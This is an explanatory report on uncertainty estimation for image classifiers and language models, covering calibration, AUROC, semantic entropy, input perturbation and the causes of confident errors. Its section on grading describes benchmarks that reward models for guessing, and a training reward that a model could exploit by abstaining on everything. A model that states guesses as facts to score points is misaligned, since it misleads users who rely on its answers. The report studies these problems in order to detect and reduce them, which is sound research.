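# Uncertainty estimation by input perturbation, and telling confident errors from correct answers

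## What do confidence and uncertainty mean for a neural network?

Uncertainty estimation assigns each output of a neural network a number that tracks how likely the output is to be wrong. Engineers use these numbers to decide which outputs to act on and which to pass to a person. One way to get them is input perturbation, in which the engineer changes an image or a question without changing its correct answer, runs the network again, and treats a changed output as a sign of uncertainty. Simpler methods take a probability directly from the network, but they have trouble detecting wrong answers that the network gives with the same high confidence as right ones. Much of the interest in perturbation comes from the hope that it can catch some of these errors.

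This report covers two kinds of neural network. An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both compute probabilities before producing an output, and these probabilities are the starting point for defining confidence.

### How a network produces a confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one real number for each label, its logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

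$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the label with the largest $p_k$, and that value is by convention its confidence. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising the cat logit to 6 increases the cat probability to 0.991.

The formula guarantees that the probabilities add up to one, but not that they match how often the network is right. Only an experiment can show whether answers given a probability of 0.936 are correct 936 times in a thousand. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out that the exponential turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities, so the probabilities are seldom close to equal, whatever the input. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten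 digits, its average confidence was 91%.

A language model applies a softmax at every step, over its whole vocabulary of tokens. The probability of a complete answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, given a question $x$, is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Token probabilities are below one, so their product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Practitioners therefore usually take the product's $n$-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or their plain average. Both measure how probable the wording was, which can differ a good deal from the chance that the answer is true. One reason is that the model splits probability between wordings that state the same fact, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

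Mathematics problems show a second difference, because the model writes out its reasoning before the final number. Once the reasoning has gone wrong, the wrong number may follow from it almost with certainty. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) measured this on several small open models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 70.1% of the problems in GSMHard, a difficult set of arithmetic word problems, and the average gap between its answer-token confidence and its accuracy was 0.298. A model that was always fully confident would have a gap of $1 - 0.701 = 0.299$, so the final tokens must have had a probability close to 1 on right and wrong answers alike. Taking the geometric mean over the whole reasoning trace reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.256.

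One can also ignore the model's internals and ask it for a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models usually state somewhat lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones, but that it is still high in many settings. It also reports that the two averages are nearly equal for one setting of a DeepSeek model. Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that variously favour stated confidence, token probabilities, or agreement among repeated answers, and shows that the ranking can change with how one measures it, even for the same answers.

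A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence is as high as that of typical correct answers. The definition is relative because a confidence of 0.85 may be high for one network and low for another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the word "hallucination" to something close to this, an incorrect response that expresses no uncertainty. They found that only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compares the practical problem to that of a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated, and so misses any mistake the student made without hesitating.

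### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the thing being predicted. For example, nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, however many earlier tosses they have seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which is 5, but GPT-4o mini answered 6. The digit is not random, and a model with the right training would get it right. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) calls the two types data uncertainty and model uncertainty. It counts an image with too little resolution as a case of data uncertainty, because the missing detail is not there to learn from.

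The usual account is that more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. This is a good first approximation, but some cases don't fit it neatly. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so whether the uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the analyst has chosen to model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the division is incomplete. Its example is essentially an outcome that depends on a hidden two-way switch, which ordinary data never reveals. The uncertainty stays at $\log 2$ however much of that data arrives, but observing the switch once removes it, so it is not aleatoric.

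Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, gives the example of learning that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each entirely certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain. For confident errors, the split is mostly useful as a reminder that a lack of knowledge may not show up in the output, as with the digit 6, which was an epistemic failure whatever probability the model gave it.

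### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

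$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the $n$ test answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the mean confidence there. Because of the absolute value, ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Michael and colleagues therefore also report the plain difference, mean confidence minus accuracy.

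Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a plot of true positives against false positives, but there is an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher score. With $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong ones and scores $s$,

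$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R \, n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

A score that ranks perfectly gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

Suppose a model gives four answers. Those with confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 are right, and the one with 0.8 is wrong. Of the three pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in only one, so the AUROC is 1/3, which is worse than guessing. With bins of width 0.1, each answer falls in its own bin, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, so the ECE is their average, 0.4. With all four answers in one wide bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. Four answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows that an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the bins,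 and that a score can look calibrated even when it ranks a wrong answer above most of the right ones.

The image networks that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested show the opposite mismatch when the softmax maximum is the score. These networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Mean confidence when wrong | AUROC |
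|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

An 86% confidence in a misread digit is badly misleading if taken as the probability of being correct. The ranking is still excellent, because the correctly read digits scored even higher. However, a high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. On MNIST, the area under the precision-recall curve for catching errors was only 48%, which means that about half of the flagged digits were real errors, averaged over possible cut-offs.

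Both ECE and AUROC describe a batch of answers whose correctness someone has already checked. Neither can flag a single new answer.

### Selective answering

A confidence score usually serves as a filter. The operator sets a threshold, lets through the answers that score above it, and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers pass the filter. Retained error, often called selective risk in the literature, is the error rate among those answers. The two should be reported together because a filter that withholds nearly everything can have a very low retained error and still be useless.

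In the four-answer example, answering everything gives an error rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.75 keeps the answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, one right and one wrong, so coverage falls to half and the error rate among the retained answers rises to 50%. The error rate rises because the confidence scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured coverage and retained error for five open-weight language models on 142 factual questions. Each question also had a version with its main referent missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On the complete questions, coverage was 98.3% and retained error was 39.1%. On the incomplete ones, the models often asked for clarification and coverage dropped to 66.3%, but retained error rose to 52.0%, meaning that more than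 half of the answers they still gave were wrong.

The wording of the answers did little to show which ones were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate among attempted answers from about 44% to 40.2%.

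### Resampling and semantic entropy

A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, unless it is set to always pick the most likely one, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Resampling means asking the model the same question several times and checking how much the answers agree. Researchers use it as the baseline for evaluating perturbation of language models.

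The difficulty is to decide what counts as agreement. "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" differ as strings and agree as answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, handle this in the following way. They first draw ten answers from the model. They then group the answers by mutual entailment. One sentence entails another if its truth makes the other true, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes that judgement, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. Finally they add up the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$ and compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

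$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

When token probabilities are not available, a simpler version sets $p_c$ to the share of sampled answers in the group, and it did about as well in their tests.

If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$ nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten were different, it would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Self-consistency, the share of answers in the largest group, is a cruder measure and is 0.7 here. If all ten answers have the same meaning, entropy is 0 and self-consistency is 1, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

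Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and the *Nature* paper established it as a detector of false answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. The models had to answer without supporting passages. GPT-4 graded one answer per question, sampled at low randomness, against the reference answer. The researchers then used the entropy of ten other answers to predict whether the graded answer was wrong. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, about 0.1 higher than entropy over exact wordings (0.691). Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal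 state gave 0.687.

The grouping step can also make mistakes. In one example, the model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put these dates in separate groups and reported uncertainty about an answer that was right.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, still includes semantic entropy with the same two-way entailment rule. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on a different benchmark. *BEACON* promotes a rival detector, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but the drop is large enough to show that the 2024 study's 0.790 depends on the models and questions used there.

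Farquhar and colleagues look for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as those caused by a common misconception in its training data. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, say that entropy measures fail completely on these repeated errors.

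Two papers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist through every rewording and every change of sampling settings they tried. "Stable error" is a safer name for a wrong answer that does not change, as long as one states which changes it was stable under.

### Perturbing the input

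Resampling repeats the same question and lets the random choice of tokens vary, while perturbation changes the input in ways that keep the right answer the same and checks whether the output changes. A photograph might be slightly rotated or cropped, and a question might be reworded. In a made-up example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model asked for a company's profit in the second quarter of 2024 answers $3.7 billion, but when asked how much profit the company reported for that quarter, it answers $4.1 billion. The company had only one profit figure for the quarter, so at least one answer is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true figure. Ten runs of the first wording might all have returned $3.7 billion. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that one is wrong, because a model whose answer stays the same under every rewording may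 know the answer or may be repeating the same mistake.

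## Why can a model be confident and wrong?

A network computes its answer and its confidence from the same logits, so a fault that makes the answer wrong can also make the confidence high. This confidence can take two forms. A language model may put a high probability on a wrong token, or it may state a guess without hedging while its probabilities are spread over many alternatives. The text sounds equally sure in both cases, but a detector that uses the probabilities might catch the error only in the second case. The causes below differ in which form they explain.

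### Inputs far from the training data

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network assigns almost 100% confidence to its prediction for nearly any input, once that input is multiplied by a large enough number.

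1. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input and blocking it, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within a region every logit has the form $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.
2. Take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray $\alpha x$ with growing $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region that it has left. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must end up in one region and stay there.
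3. In that last region the logits are $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The label $k^*$ with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads every other label $j$ by $\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x + a_{k^*} - a_j$, which grows without limit.
4. The softmax depends only on these leads, and it tends to 1 for $k^*$:

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha (v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_{k^*} - a_j)}} \;\to\; 1$$

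Suppose there are two labels and the first label's logit exceeds the second's by $2\alpha - 3$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network predicts the second label with confidence 0.73. It predicts the first with confidence 0.95 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 5$, although the input has become no clearer. The word "nearly" in the theorem allows for rays on which two labels tie exactly. The proof also assumes that no two labels have the same $v_k$, and it would be very unusual for two to match in a trained network. Dividing all logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, only delays the rise in confidence until $\alpha$ is larger.

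Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Pixel values have a maximum, so the scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem does not strictly apply to a bounded space. But when the researchers moved the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

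Networks can also be confident and wrong on less artificial inputs. The CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to classify animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. The digit network had a mean confidence of 82% on a set of handwritten letters, though some letters look like digits.

To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues took noise images, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and trained the network to give all labels equal probability there. This reduced mean confidence on such noise from 100% to 11% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 80% to 26% for one trained on house-number images, without increasing the test error. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training images more closely than noise does, stayed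 at 76%. The theorem also still applied after this training, and scaling the noise by a factor of about 45 brought confidence back to 99.9%.

A different architecture can remove the effect. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all logits therefore approach zero and all labels become equally probable. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes as the input moves away from the data.

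Extrapolation explains confidence on inputs unlike anything in training. It explains less well why a model confidently misreads a digit from the ordinary test set. The scaling argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list.

### Training that continues after the errors are gone

Developers usually train classifiers on the log loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is zero only when $p_y = 1$, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

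The easiest way to lower the loss further is to enlarge the logits. In the earlier example, a picture of a cat produced logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, and a cat probability of 0.936. Doubling the logits leaves the answer unchanged but raises the probability to 0.997 and lowers the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. If a new picture produces the same logits but shows a fox, doubling them raises the confidence in the wrong answer by the same amount, and the loss on that picture rises from 4.1 to 8.0. Once the network has learned all its training labels, it misclassifies no training pictures, so the training loss does not penalize larger logits.

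Guo and colleagues made this the standard explanation of overconfident image networks in 2017. They observed that log loss on test images could get worse while accuracy was still improving. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, counteracts the growth of the logits but may not stop it. Hein and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, yet their CIFAR-100 network had a mean confidence of 75.1% on test images and an accuracy of 68.0%. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 94.9% and an accuracy of 91.1%, while on MNIST the confidence was slightly below the accuracy. Gaps of 4 or 7 points matter to anyone who reads confidence as a probability, but an average gap does little to explain why a particular wrong answer has a confidence of 99%.

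If an outcome occurs with frequency $q$ and a model assigns it probability $p$, the expected log loss $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$ is smallest at $p = q$, so the loss does not in itself favour overconfidence. Overconfidence appears when the network has fitted its training labels so well that it is always right on the training set. A language model trained on a very large amount of text is further from fitting its data this closely, and its probabilities tend to follow the frequencies in the text. If an error is common in the text, the model can therefore assign it a high probability.

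### False statements and rare facts in the training text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss falls when its predictions match what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote is true. If nine out of ten texts complete a sentence with the same misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives that misconception a probability of 0.9. The model is then well calibrated as a predictor of text but confident in a false claim. Ten samples would all repeat the misconception about 35% of the time, and in most other cases only one or two would differ.

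*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in training data among the causes of false output, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". It briefly cites earlier studies in which models reproduced such errors, and adds that later training removes some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. There is little doubt that models reproduce errors this way, but it is much less clear how large a share of today's confident errors this explains.

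Most of their paper concerns a less obvious point, which is that perfectly true text would not be enough. The proof compares writing with judging. Take a mixture of true statements and random false ones in equal parts, and count a statement as judged true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the error rate of these judgements (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ the share of false statements when the model generates text itself. Then

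$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false statements that the model might produce. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the probability that the model and the training distribution place on statements above the cut-off. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. For facts with no pattern to learn, judging can be little better than tossing a coin. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ near one half and far more false statements than true ones, the bound comes close to 1.

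Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts, since nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that, on such facts, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of things seen only once in a sample estimates how often the next observation will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in 100 million examples, the correction terms in the theorem subtract about two percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%, less $\delta$. The capitals of countries cause few such errors because they appear repeatedly in training text.

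A model can make these errors without giving its answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Resampling would have exposed the guess, but we still need to explain why the model gave a date at all.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever $p > 0$, even when the model picks a person's birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

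A penalty of $L$ points for wrong answers changes the calculation. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,L$$

which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks announce the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit.

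OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published alongside the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much the scoring rule matters. The scores in the last three rows are calculated from the percentages, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour in response to the penalty.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
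|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score without penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with penalty 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with penalty 3 | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, with almost three times as many false answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points would have reversed the order.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's later version in *Nature*, tests how a safety measure fares under ordinary grading. Four leading models of late 2025, one each from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because some of the withheld guesses would have been correct. A developer who selects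 models by accuracy would therefore leave the check out.

These comparisons show that the incentive exists. Testing whether it affects what models learn requires changing the reward during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does this with the small open model Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual scheme rewards only correct answers, while this one gives the same reward for an explicit expression of uncertainty. The original model rarely abstained. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Of the PopQA questions it still answered, it got 40.2% right, compared with 22.3% before the training. On GPQA, its accuracy was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. A model could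 maximize this reward by abstaining on everything, yet this one went on answering and mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the size of the reward for abstaining and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without severe losses in performance, especially for larger models.

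Changing the reward helps, but about 60% of the answers Qwen3-8B still gave on PopQA were wrong. A model can only learn to withhold guesses that it can distinguish from what it knows.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

It would be natural to assume that a confidently wrong model lacks the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found many cases where it does not. They looked for them with a test in three steps:

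1. *The model can answer the question.* It receives the plain question after three worked examples and answers six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. All six answers must match the reference.
2. *It gets the same question wrong in a different prompt.* The question now follows some introductory text, and the most probable answer is false.
3. *Its certainty exceeds a threshold.* The researchers choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes when it sorts equal numbers of right and wrong answers into certain and uncertain.

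The researchers used two kinds of introductory text. In the "Child" setting, someone with a big school project asks in a childlike tone for help with the tricky parts. The "Alice-Bob" setting describes two students taking a hard test, where half marks are enough to pass and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Alice is the smarter student, and Bob will answer. This text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Both settings end with one worked example. To make sure the errors were real, the researchers threw out answers that were just synonyms or variants of the right one, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

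Simhi and colleagues tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from two collections of trivia and web searches. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the measure.

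This figure is a share of the errors made on questions that the model can answer, not of all errors. The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can also be low. For the base Mistral model in the Child setting, it was a token probability of only 0.5. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, however, about 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

Some wrong answers will always score above a certainty threshold by chance. To test whether chance explained these errors, the researchers compared the high-certainty errors in the Child setting with those in the Alice-Bob setting. They measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either, then did the same for 10,000 random selections of errors of the same size. For Mistral on the trivia questions, with token probability as the measure, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for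 random selections. The overlap was above chance in all 36 combinations of model, question set and measure, so these errors are not just noise. Still, the largest overlap was 36%, so in every combination, more than 60% of the questions with a high-certainty error in at least one setting had it in only one. That is mildly encouraging for perturbation, especially since the model had answered the plain question correctly six times out of six.

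The model may give mediocre answers to the Alice-Bob text because it is imitating Bob. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, addressed this objection by using more natural prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. On questions the models could answer, the natural prompts and the Alice-Bob text led to errors in 3% to 14% of cases, with only slightly fewer errors from the natural prompts. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

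*HACK* sorts false answers by whether the model can produce the right one and by how certain it is of the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer available | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Right answer not available | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The first row requires six correct answers out of six, and the second requires zero. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. To test whether the rows reflect a real difference, Simhi and colleagues added a vector to the models' internal activations that pointed from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. This can only bring out knowledge the model already has. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the right answer was available, and 5% to 7% of the others. The difference supports the division, though even at best about four out of five errors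 remained.

With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on answerable questions had high certainty. Combining the extremes of the two ranges suggests that when the surrounding text changes, a model will give a certain but wrong reply to between 0.3% and 6% of the questions it can answer. These are a minority of errors, but they are hard for any filter based on probabilities to catch, because the model passes every reasonable test of knowing the answer.

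### Reasoning that concentrates errors

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it also affects how their remaining errors look to an observer. A common way to combine several sampled answers is to vote, taking the most frequent one. This works when the correct answers agree and the wrong ones differ from each other. If most samples give the same wrong answer, voting selects it.

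Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this by comparing the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning models normally differ from others in their training data, training method and size, so one cannot attribute a difference in results to the reasoning. The open model Qwen3 avoids this problem because its reasoning can be turned on or off in the same weights. Althoubi tested it at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with four models from other families. Each model, with the two modes of Qwen3 counted separately, answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

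The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the value $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a\,(n_a - 1)}{n\,(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are right, and of the six wrong ones, four are 12 and two are 15. Then $C = (4\cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1)/(6 \cdot 5) \approx 0.47$. The index ranges from 0, when all six wrong answers differ, to 1, when they are identical. The study averages the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

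| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The first three benchmarks are mathematics problems with free-form answers, and the last two are multiple-choice questions. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of ten increases out of ten would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not quite independent because the same two models appear in all of them. Four of the ten differences are individually compatible with zero, so the evidence for an effect depends on all ten being in the same direction.

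A model that makes fewer errors also makes them on different problems. The 8B model had at least two wrong answers on only 25 of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with reasoning off. Those 25 may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had at least two wrong answers. One comparison was dropped because only seven problems qualified. In all nine of the others, the index still rose with reasoning on, by a median of 0.124, so the choice of problems explains little of the effect.

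On the mathematics problems, part of the rise comes from the answers being less varied. The 8B model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice questions, both modes used the same four or ten options, but with reasoning more of the wrong answers fell on the same options. It is not known why. Written reasoning may remove careless slips, which lead to varied wrong answers, and leave misunderstandings that lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly, but the experiment does not test this.

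Reasoning makes errors more concentrated, but it also leaves far fewer problems on which wrong answers can win a vote, and the two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. Wrong answers can win only if they are numerous, so Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Reasoning reduced their share from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, a factor of 2.7. On these problems, the vote still found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This suggests that voting works less well with reasoning on such problems, but there are so few of them that the difference could be chance.

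Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote agreed with the plain vote in 98.5% of cases and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed.

The weight on the answer token's probability was especially unreliable. In a combination of six signals fitted to the 8B model, a higher probability counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. This reversal did not occur in the 32B model. The 8B result fits the near-certain final tokens that Ma and colleagues found on arithmetic problems. In both cases, the probability mostly measures how firmly the reasoning has settled on an answer.

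## Can a perfectly calibrated model still hide its errors?

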